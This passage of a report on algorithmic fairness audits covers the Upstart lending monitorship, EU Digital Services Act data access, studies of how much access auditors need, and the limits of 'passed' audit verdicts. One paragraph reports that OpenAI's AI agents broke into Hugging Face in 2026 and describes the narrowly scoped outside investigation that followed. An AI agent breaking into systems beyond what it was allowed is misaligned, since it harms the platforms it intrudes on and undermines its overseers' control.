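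The monitor examined the model's approvals and interest rates, but not Upstart's marketing or how it treated borrowers afterwards. It left out applicants whom every partner bank's own rules would have excluded. It also tested only the model Upstart was using after the dispute began. By then the company had switched from grouping universities by their students' entrance-test scores to grouping them by graduates' earnings. The monitor's results therefore can't confirm or refute the Center's original complaint.

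Upstart didn't know its applicants' race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and the monitor used those estimates. Someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white counted as half a person in each group.

In its second report, Relman Colfax set the threshold for the impact ratio at 0.90 instead of the 0.80 common in employment. It reasoned that developers can adjust an automated credit model and measure the effect more easily than employers can with most hiring tests, so smaller disparities are worth investigating. A threshold also keeps tiny disparities from blocking large improvements. For example, a rule against any worsening might exclude the firm's hypothetical model, which raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

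The monitor found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in early 2021, and again in later data. Because of the agreement, readers of the public reports cannot tell whether the ratio was also below 0.80. The finding did not establish that Upstart had broken the law. The monitor chose not to adjust for creditworthiness because a lender may be able to measure even a legitimate factor in a less discriminatory way.

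Interest rates also differed somewhat for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none of the differences reached the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations, so the monitor considered them too small to pursue. The parties' joint press release, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2024), nevertheless said that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

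### The search for a fairer model

Because of the disparity in approvals, the monitor, Relman Colfax, had to look for alternative models. It tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings, retrained the model each time, and compared accuracy and approvals. Its third report describes two of the resulting models in detail.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
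|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error (confidential scale) | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised it to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more with either model because it collected a fee for each accepted loan, but the banks and investors that funded the loans might have earned less.

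The profit estimates assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. Upstart had repayment records only for people it had approved, so the estimates left out any mistakes the model made in rejecting people who would have repaid. When the monitor looked at predictions of default and ignored the risk that borrowers would repay early, Model 2 did as well as the existing model.

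The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. Lenders update models routinely, so this isn't evidence that Upstart was avoiding the recommendation. The monitor could no longer propose a specific replacement, so it recommended that Upstart use the same method on future models.

### How much accuracy is a fairer model worth?

The parties had agreed to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but they had not defined how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still qualify. That limit became the main dispute.

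Because a model's error varies from one test sample to another, the monitor calculated a range of uncertainty for the average error of Upstart's model, about 10 points in either direction. It proposed treating any alternative model within that range as comparable. Upstart instead tested its model and the alternative on the same samples and looked at the difference between them.

An invented example shows why the answers can conflict. Suppose the existing model has errors of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five samples, and a fairer model's error is 3 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is 100, with a standard error of about 3.5. The fairer model's average is 103, which is within the monitor's range. It fails under Upstart's method because it did worse on every sample.

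Upstart's method is better at detecting whether accuracy has fallen, but it doesn't show whether the fall is large enough to matter. The monitor was trying to judge whether it mattered, but the range in its rule shrinks as the number of test samples grows. With 15 samples instead of five, the range would have been about 5 points, although a 5-point loss of accuracy would cost lenders the same however many samples were tested. The parties could have avoided much of this problem by agreeing at the start on the largest acceptable loss, in accuracy or in money.

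The monitor had some evidence that small losses might not last. It trained a standard model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used later data to choose the fairer model's variables, which may have helped that model on the later loans.

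Upstart said the monitor's approach would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and declined to adopt it. In its final report in March 2024, Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a lender that insisted on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that the lender's testing could then become "window-dressing".

Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations. It improved its testing before each model update and began searching for alternatives whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90. But it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, citing the cost. The company said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

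The monitor published four of the eight reports the parties had scheduled. Even so, the monitorship gave an outside auditor unusual freedom. Relman Colfax chose a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, reported a result its client wouldn't have wanted, and publicly disagreed with that client.

### A legal right to platform data

The Upstart arrangement depended on the company's agreement. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead gives researchers a legal route to data held by the largest online platforms. Before the Act, researchers depended on platforms' voluntary schemes, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

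Researchers now propose their own question and ask for the non-public data they need to answer it. The project must study one of the "systemic risks" the Act covers, which include discrimination, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, such as Ireland for TikTok, decides whether to approve the request.

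Applicants have to show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, they must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results. They get only the data necessary for the project. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, platforms publish catalogues of available data, but researchers may request data that isn't listed. The regulator, not the platform, decides how researchers get access.

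A platform can't refuse an approved request outright, but it has 15 days to ask the regulator to change it. It can ask only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then decides.

The system started slowly. One team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on the new procedures. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team learned on February 19, 2026, that its application had failed five of seven conditions. Among other things, the team hadn't given enough evidence of its independence or its data security. One rejection doesn't show that the conditions are unreasonable, but the legal right to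 data access is of little use to researchers who can't meet them.

By May 20, 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official quoted in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The official said the process was improving.

Researchers and platforms may also disagree about what the law covers. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms can interpret "data" as ready-made sets of anonymous totals, because neither the Act nor the detailed rules define the term. If regulators accept that interpretation, researchers will be free to ask their own questions but may not get the records they need to answer them.

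Article 40 also covers only a short list of services. LinkedIn is on it, and according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. A vendor like pymetrics would almost certainly fall outside the list. Anyone who wanted its records would still need the vendor's consent or a different law.

### How much access does a fairness audit need?

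If a company won't reveal how its model works, an auditor may still be able to measure disparities from the model's decisions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much inside access helps. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that make yes-or-no predictions, on artificial data. They made some fairer than others, so that the gap between two groups' average predictions varied widely.

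They then trained a second set of models, called probes, to act as auditors and estimate each classifier's gap. They varied three things:

- Data: the probe saw the classifier's responses to between 4 and 100 queries.
- Access: it saw only the final prediction, or also the raw score behind it, or also the classifier's internal calculations.
- Computing power: the probe had between about 500 and 200,000 adjustable parameters.

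More data and computing power improved the estimates more than greater access did. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's predictions. An auditor who compares yes-or-no decisions for 50 people in each group, with about half of them approved, has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 770 people in each group, even if the auditor can read the code.

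The pymetrics projects fit this pattern, because researchers found the disparities using applicants' records, without examining the source code.

However, the study's classifiers were much simpler than most commercial systems. Each used only five inputs, and the artificial data had none of the missing records or changing applicant pools that complicate real audits. The probes were also trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers whose gaps were already known, which a real auditor would seldom have. The experiment covered only one fairness criterion. The results support giving priority to data when the aim is to measure a gap in outcomes, but they don't show how many records an auditor needs for a particular system.

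Access mattered more for other tasks. When Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answered a query by reporting the model's response to a different input, seeing the model's internal calculations was decisive in catching the deception. An auditor who can't trust a company's records therefore has a stronger case for inside access. So does one looking for a fairer model. Relman Colfax could not have found Model 2 from a list of approvals, because finding it required retraining Upstart's model many times with different variables and settings.

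### When the data are too well protected

Even an auditor who gets data may get a version too altered to be useful. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They gave the auditor totals only, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them. The auditor had to compare outcomes between groups, which the researchers considered one of the simplest tasks in the field. Yet common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing information or replacing real records with artificial ones, could greatly increase the errors in audits of individual records.

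Artificial records are a particular problem for fairness audits. The software that generates them imitates the overall patterns in the real data and can lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. The auditor might then miss a disparity that affects those minorities.

Totals can be safer to share than individual records. A company can add a small random number to each count, a technique known as differential privacy, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. If this noise changes the number of people selected by five, the selection rate changes by a quarter of a percentage point for a group of 2,000 people, but by 25 points for a group of 20.

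But an auditor can use totals to answer only the questions that someone had in mind when compiling them. If a company supplies one table by race and another by sex, the auditor cannot check Black women separately, however accurate the tables are. To keep control of the scope, the auditor must be able to specify the tables or run the calculations on the original records. Zaccour and colleagues warn that companies could otherwise release poor data, claim to be transparent and leave disparities hidden.

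### Close access, narrow questions

A 2026 investigation at the AI company OpenAI shows that auditors can have close inside access and still have little control over the scope. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company admitted three researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined seven specific questions. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and related incidents before and after the attack were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR could describe the terms and add a statement on whether important material was missing. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access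 to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment in drafting and editing the report, but it stood by its conclusions.

### What companies fear

Companies have real reasons to limit access, but each can be addressed without letting the company choose the questions. Goyal and colleagues point out that even someone who can only submit queries may be able to copy a model's behaviour or extract personal information from its training data. An auditor with the code could reveal more. Companies also worry, as employers did under New York's hiring law, that a bad result will become evidence in a lawsuit.

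| Fear | Protection that leaves the scope alone | Protection that narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors learn trade secrets | Auditor works in a secure room; a third party settles disputes over what to remove from the report | Company decides which parts of the system to show, or redacts whatever it likes |
| Personal data leak | Auditor analyses full records securely and publishes only totals | Company deletes race from the records, or supplies only totals it has chosen |
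| Findings lead to lawsuits | Company gets time to fix problems before publication, and limited legal protection while it does so | Company keeps results secret, or rules out tests it might fail |

Secure access makes an audit slower and more expensive. Relman Colfax reported that the safeguards for Upstart's confidential data made testing much more laborious than it would have been for the company's own staff or a regulator. A public body could build secure facilities once and let many auditors use them, instead of leaving each company and auditor to design their own.

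Trade secrets are easier to protect if the company can't use secrecy to weaken a finding. The 2026 pymetrics data agreement let the company remove confidential information but not edit the results. The parties can still disagree about what is confidential, and Article 40 leaves that decision to a regulator. Upstart's agreement went further than protecting trade secrets required, because publishing an impact ratio would not have revealed how the model worked.

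Lawsuits are harder to deal with, since a company may fear an accurate finding most of all. The two groups' promise not to sue Upstart reduced that risk, though borrowers and regulators could still sue. The groups gave up the option of suing before they knew what the monitor would find, but the promise was conditional. If Upstart refused a recommendation and didn't fix the problem within 30 days of being notified, the groups regained the right to sue.

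## What does a statement that a system "passed" its audit establish?

An employer choosing hiring software may learn only that the product passed its audit. "Passed" could mean at least five things, listed here from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What "passed" might mean | Evidence needed | Why the weaker claims don't establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The code does what the company's documents describe | The code, the results of running it, and some proof that the company really uses it | (weakest claim) |
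| The models the auditor tested met the criterion on test data | Each model's selection rates for each group in that data | Code can correctly report a failure, and staff can ignore the result or skip the check |
| Released models meet the criterion for real applicants | Selection records for each job, with applicants' race and sex | Applicants may differ from the people in the test data, and the auditor may have tested only a few models |
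| The system is lawful | Evidence that it measures what the job requires, a search for equally effective alternatives, and a legal judgment | An impact ratio bears on only part of one legal test, and audits often omit age and disability |
| The system is fair | Reasons for choosing one standard of fairness over others, and evidence that the system meets it | The law permits some things that many people consider unfair |

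An auditor has to check each claim separately, because a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.7 fails the four-fifths rule but may still be lawful.

How well the results for tested models generalize to released ones also depends on how many the auditor tested. If one in ten of a vendor's models failed, an auditor who checked seven at random would find no failures 48% of the time. The auditor would need to check 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

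### What the pymetrics verdict supported

The 2020 audit gave good evidence for the weakest claim, which was about the code. It gave less evidence for the second claim because the auditors had full data for only one model. It could not support the three stronger claims because it didn't cover job performance or real applicants, for whom the later study found failures.

Wilson and colleagues disclosed all these gaps, but a hurried reader could easily miss some of them. The verdict on page 2 of their white paper is "subject to the qualifications and limitations" in two later sections, which begin on pages 8 and 11. The summary mentions several exclusions, including job performance and other definitions of fairness, but not back-testing, which is listed on page 8. The caveat most relevant to what happened later, that the reference group might not resemble real applicants, is on page 18, outside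 both sections, so a reader who looked them up would still miss it.

The verdict included a statement that the models conform to the four-fifths rule. Adding "on the reference group" to that statement would have made clear that it didn't cover applicants.

Other people's summaries went further. HR Brew wrote that the auditors had verified "that decisions passed the four-fifths rule", which sounds like a finding about job applicants. Pymetrics' chief executive gave Axios a description that could be read the same way. Bommasani and colleagues were more careful, writing in a footnote that the seven models the auditors inspected "were constrained to avoid adverse impact during training".

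Sarah Bana, who co-wrote that study, told Smith that when buyers read that a product has been audited, "you tend to take that finding at face value". She was talking about the aggregate results pymetrics had published, not the Northeastern audit. Her remark is plausible, but it was an impression, not based on a survey of pymetrics' clients.

People can also read too much into a failed audit. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, an article for human resources managers, reported that many Black and Asian applicants had applied for positions where the system "discriminated against their racial group". The study it described found adverse impact but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

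### Audit-washing

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu compare audit-washing to greenwashing. An audit that is inadequate or lacks clear standards gives false assurance that a company is following laws and norms. The company gets credit without doing the work, and the audit may distract people from the harm it was supposed to prevent.

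Goodman and Trehu use Google as an example. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring a company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although it had lost several court rulings during the same period, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Goodman and Trehu explain that such an assessment measures a company against its own goals, whereas an audit should measure it against someone else's standard.

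They also see a risk of audit-washing in Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit, even though its findings were harsh. The auditors called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal", but their report contained no firm commitments from Facebook, which said it would adopt some of the recommendations and not others. This seems to be a different problem, because Facebook could ignore the report but nobody who read it would have been falsely reassured.

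The pymetrics audit is hard to call audit-washing under this definition, because it used a public standard and its finding about the code still stands. The term fits better when a company overstates a finding in its publicity, as HireVue did. Another hiring-software company, RippleMatch (2023), headed a press release "RippleMatch Passes babl.ai Bias Audit Unanimously". The company said the audits helped ensure that its products treated candidates with "equal dignity and respect", which is more than a bias audit can establish. It also said, about two months before New York City issued the final rules for its hiring law, that the audits kept it in full compliance with that law.

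### Who narrowed the questions?

A more fundamental objection is that an audit can be accurate and well publicised but still too narrow to matter. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue that audits often cover only "a narrow range of concerns set in advance" by the developer, usually bias by race and sex, and cite the pymetrics audit as an example. In their view, checking that a tool works as intended achieves little if the tool is based on a false idea, such as that a person's face reveals whether they are trustworthy.

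They propose that auditors record seven things about a hiring tool: its name, the stage of hiring where it is used, its goal, its data, how it works, what it assumes, and where those assumptions came from. The stage matters because a tool can carry forward bias from an earlier one. Suppose recruiting software brings in 800 men and 200 women, and a screening test passes half of each group. The test's impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but 400 men and only 100 women advance.

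Sloane and colleagues write that pymetrics assumes gameplay predicts success at work. They trace this assumption to eugenics and the belief that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. That disreputable history is a good reason to demand evidence, but only validation studies could show whether the games predict performance.

Some of these assumptions are easier to test. If a vendor says its software measures a stable personality, the result shouldn't change when a candidate uploads the same CV in a different file format. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* develops checks of this kind that outsiders can run. A tool that gives inconsistent answers can't be measuring a stable trait well, but a tool could pass this check and still measure something irrelevant to the job.

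Pymetrics set only part of the scope of its audit. The company chose the criterion and the groups, but the auditors left out job performance because they felt unqualified to judge it. Sloane and colleagues would address this by putting psychologists and other social scientists on the audit team. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, who carried out the audit, say in their paper with pymetrics that an audit should ensure "technical correctness and social accountability", but theirs dealt mainly with technical correctness.

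A defender of the audit could reply that a narrow finding is better than none if the auditors publish it and others can check it, and that the auditors aren't to blame when readers exaggerate it. The later evidence supports much of this. Because the auditors published their exclusions, anyone could see that nobody outside the company had checked the back-testing. The 2026 study also applied the same four-fifths rule and found failures, so the narrow criterion had not hidden most of them, although the agreed scope did rule out combinations of race and sex.

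The defence is weaker on who is to blame for misreadings. Wilson and colleagues knew that readers might misunderstand, and they introduce their exclusions by saying that what they did not audit is just as important as what they did. They aren't responsible for HR Brew's wording, but they decided what to put in their own summary. A narrow finding can also do harm if it replaces a better check. An employer that would have tested its own applicants, but doesn't because the vendor "passed", is worse off than if there had been no audit. There is no good evidence on how often this happens.

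### Better reports

Lam and colleagues propose that auditors judge a system against published criteria and report whether it met each one. The report would also state the audit's scope and exclusions, the work the auditor did and the level of assurance it gave. Readers could then see what passing required, which might be less than they expected. The paper's 14 main criteria for New York's hiring law require the company to calculate and disclose its impact ratios, put someone in charge of the risk of bias, and assess that risk, but none sets a minimum ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 could therefore pass if the company had measured and disclosed it properly.

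Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, which sells audits of this kind, and its reports show how limited an audit opinion can be. BABL AI's *Audit Opinion on pymetrics Soft Skills Platform* (2023) examined whether the company's testing procedures met the criteria and whether its statements were free of material errors or fraud. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers software from the vendor Eightfold, likewise gives an opinion on "the bias testing and results presented by Company". Neither opinion is a finding that the tool treats groups equally. BABL AI's *Gem Independent Bias Audit* explicitly takes no position on whether the law covers the product.

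Financial auditors have four standard types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. Algorithm auditors have no equivalent set. In a report on HackerRank's image analysis software, BABL AI noted that there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. Lam and colleagues warn that without agreed meanings, even a "pass" or "fail" may be hard to interpret.

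Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest grading audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of their four levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company, although they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They designed the scheme for the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems, but the idea would also apply to hiring software. Even a high grade would cover only the question the auditor examined, so an auditor could be almost certain that a company had calculated its ratios correctly without knowing whether its hiring test predicts job performance.

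They also recommend that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models and found that none stated what would make its findings obsolete. Only three gave details of how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and only seven specified the auditors' access and resources. The paper proposes an "audit card", a standard checklist covering who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also have to explain their choices, assumptions and limitations.

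These remedies would have made different amounts of difference to the 2020 pymetrics report.

| Remedy | Effect on the pymetrics report |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | Small, because the report already explained the four-fifths rule and the cut-offs |
| Audit card | Small, because the report already covered access, payment, scope and limitations |
| Level of assurance | Moderate, by making it clearer that the auditors took the company's documents and its account of back-testing on trust |
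| Expiry conditions | Moderate, by telling employers that the verdict would lapse when pymetrics changed its code or process |
| Exclusions beside the verdict | Large, by putting back-testing and the doubts about the reference group on page 2 |

The last remedy is also the easiest, since the auditors had already drafted the wording. A company could still quote the favourable verdict alone, but a contract could require any publicity that mentions the verdict to include the exclusions.

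### A model verdict

Auditors could also avoid the word "passed". For an invented hiring tool called Larkfield, a verdict might read:

> In employers' records for 2025, Larkfield 4.2 met the four-fifths rule for both race and sex in 41 of the 44 jobs with enough applicants to test, and failed it in the three jobs named below. The auditor could not test another 17 jobs, and did not examine age, disability, combinations of race and sex, or whether the scores predict job performance. This finding expires on March 31, 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or an employer changes its cut-off.

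This shows an employer which jobs need attention and which questions remain open. Few reports are as clear, so readers usually have to ask for these details.

A buyer should ask:

- Did the auditor test this employer's applicants, at the cut-off this employer uses?
- What were the selection rates for each job and each group? Bana told HRD that employers should make these figures a condition of the contract.
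- Do the people the tool rejects really do worse? The random sample that Bana recommends would help to answer this.
- Who is liable if the tool discriminates? Bana's view is that the legal risk sits with the employer, though HRD reports that a federal judge has ruled that the vendor Workday can be treated as an employer too.

A regulator should ask:

- Which products, jobs and groups did the audit leave out, and who decided that?
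- Has the company kept the records that someone else would need to repeat the calculations?
- What did the company do about any failures?

An applicant should ask:

- Did the audit cover this job, and people of the applicant's race, sex, age and disability status?
- What evidence is there that the tool measures something the job requires?
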